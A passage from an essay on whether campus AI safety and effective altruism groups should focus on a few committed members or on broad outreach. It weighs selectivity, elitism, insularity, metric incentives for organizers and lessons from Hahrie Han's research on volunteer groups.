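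The organizers backed selective courses and exclusive membership, but when they voted on whether groups should select for talent over motivation, three agreed and nine disagreed. The example was refusing a place on a technical course to a highly motivated student with no experience of computer science or machine learning. Some of the nine may have objected to that rule and might still give talent a lot of weight.

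About a dozen votes at one workshop show what experienced organizers prefer, but not whether selection works. The organizers' main reason for selective courses was that the cohorts are better. The Yale and LSE results are only weak evidence against this, since a selective course might have better discussions even if nobody can predict who will still be involved a year later. But groups may be able to get much of this benefit without rejecting many people. Yale's organizers expected that the effort of applying and interviewing would make people value their place, and the organizers in the 2024 exercise favored an application that takes at least 15 minutes whether or not a group was selective.

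### Prestigious universities

People who call this approach elitist may be objecting to a preference for famous universities, for students with time and money, or for people who resemble a group's founders. The first complaint has received the most publicity. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described wealthy tech philanthropists as "recruiting an army of elite college students". AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses, including Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech, in the previous year and a half. Open Philanthropy paid many of their leaders through a fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses.

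The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) argued for top campuses in *The recruitment opportunity*, a pitch for its paid campus organizers. CEA said that students are still choosing their careers, and that talented, ambitious and altruistic students cluster at the world's top universities. It also cited the large share of influence attributed to the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. That share partly reflects where the movement had already put its effort.

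The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ended that program in 2022 but returned to the idea in 2024, with extra support for groups at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. CEA wants at least 50 students in each group to complete an introductory fellowship each year, and at least eight to become newly highly engaged. Eight out of 50 is 16%, so even in a group that meets CEA's target, most fellows would not become highly engaged.

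CEA uses "top" to mean universities where a high concentration of graduates become influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists. It doesn't claim that their students are the most able. Joris, who ran CEA's university groups team, wrote that most of the talented people EA wants "are just not at these few institutions". He estimated that his team had spent about 20% of its time since May on the ten groups and at least 30% on broad support programs.

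This is a reasonable defense of giving top universities some priority. A small team can only work closely with a few groups, and it makes sense to start where many promising students are in one place. But the team has to weigh a tenth hour of help for Harvard against a first hour for a university that has no group. All ten universities are also in the United States or Britain, so most German or French students would have to go abroad to attend one. One student who started an EA group in Chile with CEA's support later joined its groups team.

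It's also unclear how much a famous university reveals about a person. In the comments on *On elitism in EA*, someone involved in hiring at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, said that screening perhaps 10,000 applicants had shown no noticeable link between an elite background and success. When a colleague was skeptical, the commenter counted and found that 13 of 41 research and executive staff (32%) had attended a top-25 university, while 22% of respondents to an EA survey had attended a top-20 one. The commenter conceded that this might undercut the original claim. Rethink Priorities doesn't record where its applicants studied, so nobody can settle the question, but the exchange is a good reason to be wary of impressions about who succeeds.

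This complaint hardly applies when a campus group gives some members extra attention, because all the members attend the same university. It applies to funders deciding which groups to support, and to retreats, conferences and fellowships that select people from many universities.

### Free time and money

A short post, *EA groups should focus more on demonstrating value to new students*, argues that introductory fellowships and book clubs ask too much of students, who have to apply and do weekly readings before they know what they will get out of it. The writer thinks this is a particular obstacle for poorer students, who may already have a job alongside their degree. The writer calls these opinions "relatively uninformed" and gives no figures.

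A commenter on *On elitism in EA* cited research by Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, which found that only 20% of Oxford students had jobs and that most of those worked less than five hours a week. Nationally, 57% of students had jobs. Organizers at a university like Oxford could easily underestimate how hard it is for students elsewhere to make time for a weekly course.

*On elitism in EA* itself counts financial security as a possible advantage of recruiting from elite universities, because EA careers are less stable than teaching or medicine. The same commenter replied that the talent lost to financial barriers is worth far more than the money needed to remove them. The reply is persuasive where the barrier is as small as a few hours of reading. At the 2024 workshop, organizers voted nine to two to have participants do the readings during sessions. They wanted this because people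 often don't read at home, but reading in sessions also makes a course easier to fit around a job, and free dinners help too.

Unlike the complaint about universities, this one applies to extra attention as much as to admission. Even a group that offers extra work to everyone and concentrates on those who turn up will favor students with free time. A student who works 20 hours a week and comes to every third meeting may be more committed than one who comes to all of them. Organizers can find out by asking, and can offer that student a one-to-one at a convenient time. Paying organizers, as Open Philanthropy did, lets poorer students lead groups but doesn't help the members.

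### People like the founders

McCurdy warned that members "often resemble the original founders", especially in newer groups. This was one reason for the advice to watch who drops out, since something other than EA's ideas might be putting some people off.

Selective admission can make the problem worse if interviewers prefer people like themselves. Yale's organizers had introduced separate scores for each criterion, partly to limit unconscious bias. They also compared the people they selected with everyone they interviewed, and for several years the two groups were demographically similar. But the applicant pool was less diverse than the organizers wanted, particularly by race. A group can treat its applicants fairly and still be unrepresentative because of who hears about it and feels welcome to apply.

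One-to-ones are harder to check, because they have no applicant pool and no scores. They often grow out of friendships and shared meals, as some of Georgia Tech's did, and people tend to befriend people like themselves. So for a group that admits everyone but gives a few members most of its time, the most serious of the three complaints is that it favors people who resemble its founders.

Tracking who drops out is worthwhile, but it won't reveal much in a small group. If half the men leave a fellowship of 30 men and ten women, the same dropout rate among the women would mean five departures. A rate of 70% would mean seven. Two extra departures could easily be chance, so the organizer would do better to ask the women why they left than to wait for a clear pattern. Dropout figures also miss members who stay but never get invited to dinner. The organizer could find them by comparing the attendance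 list with a list of who has had a one-to-one this term.

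## Insularity and lost influence on campus

The case for depth depends on a group losing little when it gives most of its members less attention, which critics doubt. Committed members who mostly talk to one another may stop hearing objections, and the group may lose the support of less committed people.

### How engagement spreads

An organizer who co-founded EA Croatia and later joined the EA community in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed a model in which students become highly engaged by spending time with engaged people, and those already highly engaged rarely slip back. Engaged members involve others in projects, recommend things to read, and show by example that someone can drop other plans to work on these problems. Status matters too, since newcomers hear others call certain members "so cool" and want to be like them.

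The organizer therefore advised that highly engaged people make up at least 30% of any social and 70% to 90% of a retreat. The other retreat places should go to a few promising newcomers. Once those newcomers are highly engaged, the group invites more newcomers and repeats the process.

The evidence for this is weak. The organizer had seen it work in Cambridge, where experienced members from Stanford and Brown spent the start of a fall semester with a few students. Some of the students became highly engaged, but the visitors had picked the group because its members were promising. The claim that high engagement lasts came mostly from intuition.

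The retreat ratio also leaves little room for growth. A group with eight highly engaged members could invite only two newcomers if it wanted them to make up 20% of the retreat. If the eight are spread evenly over a four-year degree, two graduate each year. If the group held one such retreat a year and recruited no other way, both newcomers would have to become highly engaged to keep the group the same size. The ratio for socials allows many more newcomers, since eight highly engaged members are enough for an event of 26.

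A commenter worried that inviting a chosen few to these socials would create a "cool kids club" and make everyone else feel unwelcome or not good enough. The commenter instead suggested one-to-one mentoring, which needs only one experienced person for each newcomer.

A more serious problem is that contact and status can spread a mistaken belief as easily as a correct one. The organizer wanted members to reason carefully, but said that how to keep ideas accurate as they spread was "mostly a mystery to me". One reason for limiting newcomers at retreats was that they might otherwise talk among themselves and amplify unsound objections. But a newcomer who faces four committed members for every fellow newcomer will also find it hard to press a sound objection.

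### Being persuaded too easily

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) described such a retreat from a newcomer's perspective. Three months after getting involved in EA at Columbia University, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for a conference, had about thirty one-to-ones, and went on to a retreat for organizers. Almost everyone there said that AI safety was the most important problem. Banerjee knew too little to argue, had no time to read counterarguments, and went home convinced. In EA circles, saying that AI safety was the most important problem won approval, while people who doubted it had to explain themselves.

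The retreat was a success by the standards of the engagement model, because Banerjee soon became president of Columbia's EA group. But Banerjee decided months after the retreat that the reasoning had been poor, stepped down after a year, and left the movement. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that high engagement tends to last.

As an organizer, Banerjee then treated others similarly. In the last week of an introductory fellowship, five participants named the problem they thought most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Banerjee put depth over breadth by concentrating on the two who had reached the approved conclusion, AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. Banerjee urged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three.

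Banerjee suspected that the post overstated how much discussion leaders influence people, since those who become engaged may already have held similar views. That would make organizers less manipulative, but the group would be just as uniform.

### Losing the skeptics

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) is the best-known version of this criticism. It mainly criticizes judging organizers by how many new highly engaged EAs they produce. Because that number is easy to count, organizers may sacrifice things like good reasoning and a good reputation to raise it. McCurdy had similar worries about attendance. Free snacks won't raise the number of committed members as they can attendance, but an organizer can still raise it by concentrating on people who are easy to persuade.

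Hawking illustrated this with two invented students at their first fellowship session. Alice, who has met plenty of people with surprising arguments, disputes some of the assumptions. The discussion leaders thank her and carry on as if she hadn't spoken. Bob is unsure what to do with his life and hopes the arguments are right. An organizer who wants more highly engaged members will prefer to spend the next hour with Bob. That choice may be reasonable each time, but if many groups keep making it, the movement gradually fills with people like Bob.

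One commenter called the story of Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and pointed out that anyone could invent a pair in which the skeptic joins and the believer leaves. That's true, and the real cases are mostly anecdotes. A friend of Hawking's raised objections like Alice's at a fellowship and got no satisfying answers. Another commenter, an organizer at Cambridge in England, overheard about ten groups of three people calling EA a cult after passing its stall at a fair for new students. Those people were only 1% to 2% of the 2,000 to 3,000 who went by, but the organizer is unlikely to have overheard everyone who thought so.

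Hawking's own story is a problem for advocates of depth. Hawking was first put off the local group by an offer of a walk with a committee member, who would explain effective altruism and give career advice. The offer seemed too eager and reminded Hawking of student religious groups. Organizers see such one-to-ones as their best tool, but a newcomer who hasn't asked for one may see it as a sales pitch. Hawking also objected to organizers recording details of private conversations in a contact database without asking. Groups that concentrate on a few people need to remember who those people are, but they can ask permission before taking notes.

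*Bad Omens* nonetheless supports depth in AI safety. Hawking thought that one person working on the problem was worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who considered it important but not enough to change careers. Hawking was less sure about government, where a hundred civil servants who have seriously considered the ideas and will take a call from someone who knows more might be worth more than one committed EA. AI safety groups now run policy courses as well as technical ones, so this argument for depth may apply only to the technical half of their work.

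The belief that a few people matter most can also support this criticism. Hawking argued that the most valuable AI safety researchers reason unusually well, so a group that puts off careful skeptics to gain more recruits may be losing the best candidates and gaining the worst. Hawking offered no data on this, but anyone who believes that a few members produce most of the value should worry about it, since losing one of them would outweigh gaining several ordinary recruits.

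### People who leave without saying why

McCurdy discussed many of these concerns in a talk in early 2023. One of her fictional organizers, Zealous Zack, brushes off a skeptical question and moves on to the next person. Another, Exclusionary Enid, hears that a member wants to work on conflict between great powers and replies that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, so it isn't that important. The member thinks such a conflict could make other catastrophes more likely but doesn't say so, and Enid concludes that the member can't follow the argument.

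McCurdy considered Enid's mistake less common than Zack's. Both are hard to notice because people who feel put off usually leave without filling in a survey or coming to a one-to-one. Suppose 40 people start a fellowship, 20 leave, and 18 of the 20 who stay report feeling welcome. The organizer sees 90%, but if only half of those who left felt welcome, the true figure is 28 out of 40, or 70%. Hawking suggested offering pizza to people who had dropped out in exchange for their opinions, which is cheap and would reach at least some of them.

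McCurdy still favored giving some people more attention. In her ideal group, organizers hold open events at the start of the semester, then invite people who engage seriously with the ideas to discussions or dinners. Alice would get an invitation under this rule, but might not if organizers looked for agreement instead. Organizers would also have to accept that she might take much longer than Bob to commit to anything. McCurdy later said that she had become too worried about such risks and therefore not enthusiastic enough about student groups.

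### Counting careers

hbesceli worked for CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and managed some of its grants. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) writes that CEA decided whether to keep funding groups mainly by looking at members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs, which hbesceli now considers a mistake. Organizers were giving members career advice while their own funding depended on what the members chose. hbesceli would be wary of sending students to a university careers counselor whose funding depended on the students' choices, though it's hard to tell how much the incentive changed the organizers' advice.

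This applies to AI safety groups because their clearest measure of success is placements. Counting placements, as Kairos does, is fine, but if a funder tied an organizer's budget to the count, members would have reason to distrust their one-to-ones with that organizer.

McCurdy, writing about the work of CEA's growth team, responds to this kind of criticism by saying that no metric is perfect and that people can game any of them. She asks for evidence that CEA's actions are harming the community's health. The request is fair, but as she pointed out in 2023, the people who could supply that evidence tend to disappear. A reader of hbesceli's post gave a different defense, arguing that if advanced AI may arrive soon, people have less time for open-ended debate and more reason to act while still uncertain.

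AI safety groups can avoid part of this criticism. An EA group invites students to consider how to do the most good, so a student may feel tricked if the answer always turns out to be AI. An AI safety group's name makes its subject clear from the start. hbesceli thinks that people who mainly want recruits for a particular cause should be open about it and recruit for that cause directly, and a commenter on Banerjee's post wanted AI safety to have its own movement. But a separate group can still be insular. People who work on AI safety disagree about how great the risks are, which research reduces them, and whether to work for the companies that build the most powerful systems. If a group's core members all formed their views on these questions at the same dinners, their agreement would give a newcomer little evidence that those views are right.

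### Finding people and winning goodwill

Broad outreach can bring in more people, some of whom become committed members. It can also win goodwill from faculty and other students, and sometimes public support for a policy. A group may need only one of these.

Even a group that cares only about its core members needs a pool of people to draw them from. At Georgia Tech, for example, fewer than one in five fellows became engaged. One post called it inefficient for a group's most promising people to do its marketing. Donders, an organizer, replied that in a new group probably nobody else will do it, and feared that advice suited to mature groups could harm the many groups still looking for members.

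Reaching many students needn't take many hours away from a group's committed members. The organizers who pooled their views in 2024 were very confident that mailing lists and mass emails work well where the university allows them. They also voted five to two for starting with something shorter than a full fellowship, so that less effort would go to people who would leave anyway.

Six organizers thought that talks and panels with good guests were effective for recruiting at the start of the semester, and four disagreed. But all of them thought that such events improved how the rest of the campus saw the group. An organizer who judges a talk by how many people sign up afterwards may therefore cancel a useful event, though nobody in the exercise measured the value of the better reputation.

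A group's reputation depends partly on what it tells people. Nine of the organizers supported mentioning catastrophic risks explicitly in advertising, and almost none opposed it. But eight disagreed with a claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy", and only three or four agreed. The claim combines honesty with gloom, so some of the eight may have objected only to the gloom. Still, critics like Hawking would have good reason to complain about a group that sounds calm in public and desperate at its retreats.

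A few conversations can do more to reach faculty than a large event. The organizers thought most large groups did too little to reach professors. At the University of Buenos Aires, a faculty member who liked the idea of an AI safety group sent emails on its behalf, vouched for it and came to most of its sessions. A physics professor who wanted to learn about reducing bias in her research also became a regular. Professors usually stay after students graduate, so time spent on a professor may help several generations of organizers. Georgia Tech's group also put more effort into faculty in its best year.

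Goodwill among students is easier to lose than to build. Georgia Tech's group turned down about 190 applications in 2025-26. Inviting the rejected applicants to its speaker events would take almost no effort and might keep some of them friendly toward the group.

### Many small contributions

Building public support is different because people can contribute without changing careers. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, tells its local groups to raise awareness and persuade elected officials to back a moratorium. In a sample plan, a US group publishes ten articles or letters in local newspapers, generates 50 phone calls and 50 letters to members of Congress, and holds public events to attract media coverage. The plan relies on officials responding to visible public pressure.

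Robinson's group of 100 casual attendees produces no careers, but it could supply all 50 calls if half of the attendees made one each. Robinson's five committed members would have to make ten calls each, and an official's staff might notice that the same five people kept calling.

A student group at Middlebury College took this approach to charity. *300 pledges pitching effective giving at Middlebury College* describes how organizers got 300 students to sign trial pledges to give 1% of their income, in no more than 30 hours at a table. They chose "Quantity over quality" because 300 pledges of 1% are much easier to get than 30 pledges of 10%. Both would raise the same amount if incomes were equal and everyone paid, though the organizers expected that some students wouldn't. Research doesn't add up the way donations do, since 300 people who each spend 1% of their time on AI safety won't do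 the work of three full-time researchers.

Most AI safety groups exist to help members start careers, so it isn't a failure if they don't build a mass movement. But a group that wants new laws, or whose members think that governments will act only under public pressure, has a reason for breadth that the usual advice leaves out. Such a group would still need a committed core. PauseAI tells organizers to meet new volunteers one-to-one, find out what interests them and offer them specific roles. It also finds that the best volunteers are often people the organizer already knows.

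### Combining the two

Research on other kinds of volunteer groups suggests that depth and breadth can support each other. The political scientist Hahrie Han spent two years comparing local chapters of two national associations, one environmental and one for doctors. She chose six pairs of chapters. The two chapters in each pair worked on the same issue in similar communities and attracted similar people, but one got far more people involved than the other.

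Han distinguished between mobilizing, which gets already motivated people to act, and organizing, which develops people's motivation and skills. She told Good Authority that the high-engagement chapters did both. According to *How Organizations Develop Activists*, Commons Library's summary of her 2014 book, organizing came first and gave these chapters the depth that made greater breadth possible. The chapters brought volunteers together, let them decide how to do the work, and showed them how that work fitted into a larger plan.

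*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, by an organizer at EA Netherlands, draws on the book to argue, against the usual advice, that EA groups have done too much organizing and too little mobilizing. It also quotes Han's finding that all three high-engagement environmental chapters held events, such as dinners and bike rides, that mixed socializing with political work, while none of the three low-engagement chapters did. The high-engagement chapters had volunteers plan events as well as attend them.

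Han compared only three high-engagement chapters with three low-engagement ones. If three of the six had held such events by chance, they would have been the three high-engagement ones one time in 20, and this was the starkest of many differences that Han examined. Engagement may also have affected the number of events, since Han noted that the quieter chapters held fewer partly because too few people would have come. Her field experiments, reported in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), are better evidence of cause and effect. When organizations responded to people's goals and invited them to open up, people became more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings, though these are much smaller steps than changing careers.

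Han also measured an outcome that AI safety groups may not want to maximize. One of her low-engagement chapters relied on research reports, usually written by one expert working alone. An AI safety group that produced one such expert might consider its year a success. Han also co-wrote a study of local Sierra Club groups, *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010), which treated public recognition, members' engagement and the development of leaders as separate measures of effectiveness. Campus groups could also use separate measures, because a count of placements doesn't show whether professors trust the group or students find it welcoming.

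Letting volunteers run things is the practice that carries over most easily from Han's chapters. A member who plans a talk, persuades a professor to come and answers questions from 40 strangers gets responsibility and practice, and hears objections that other committed members might never raise.
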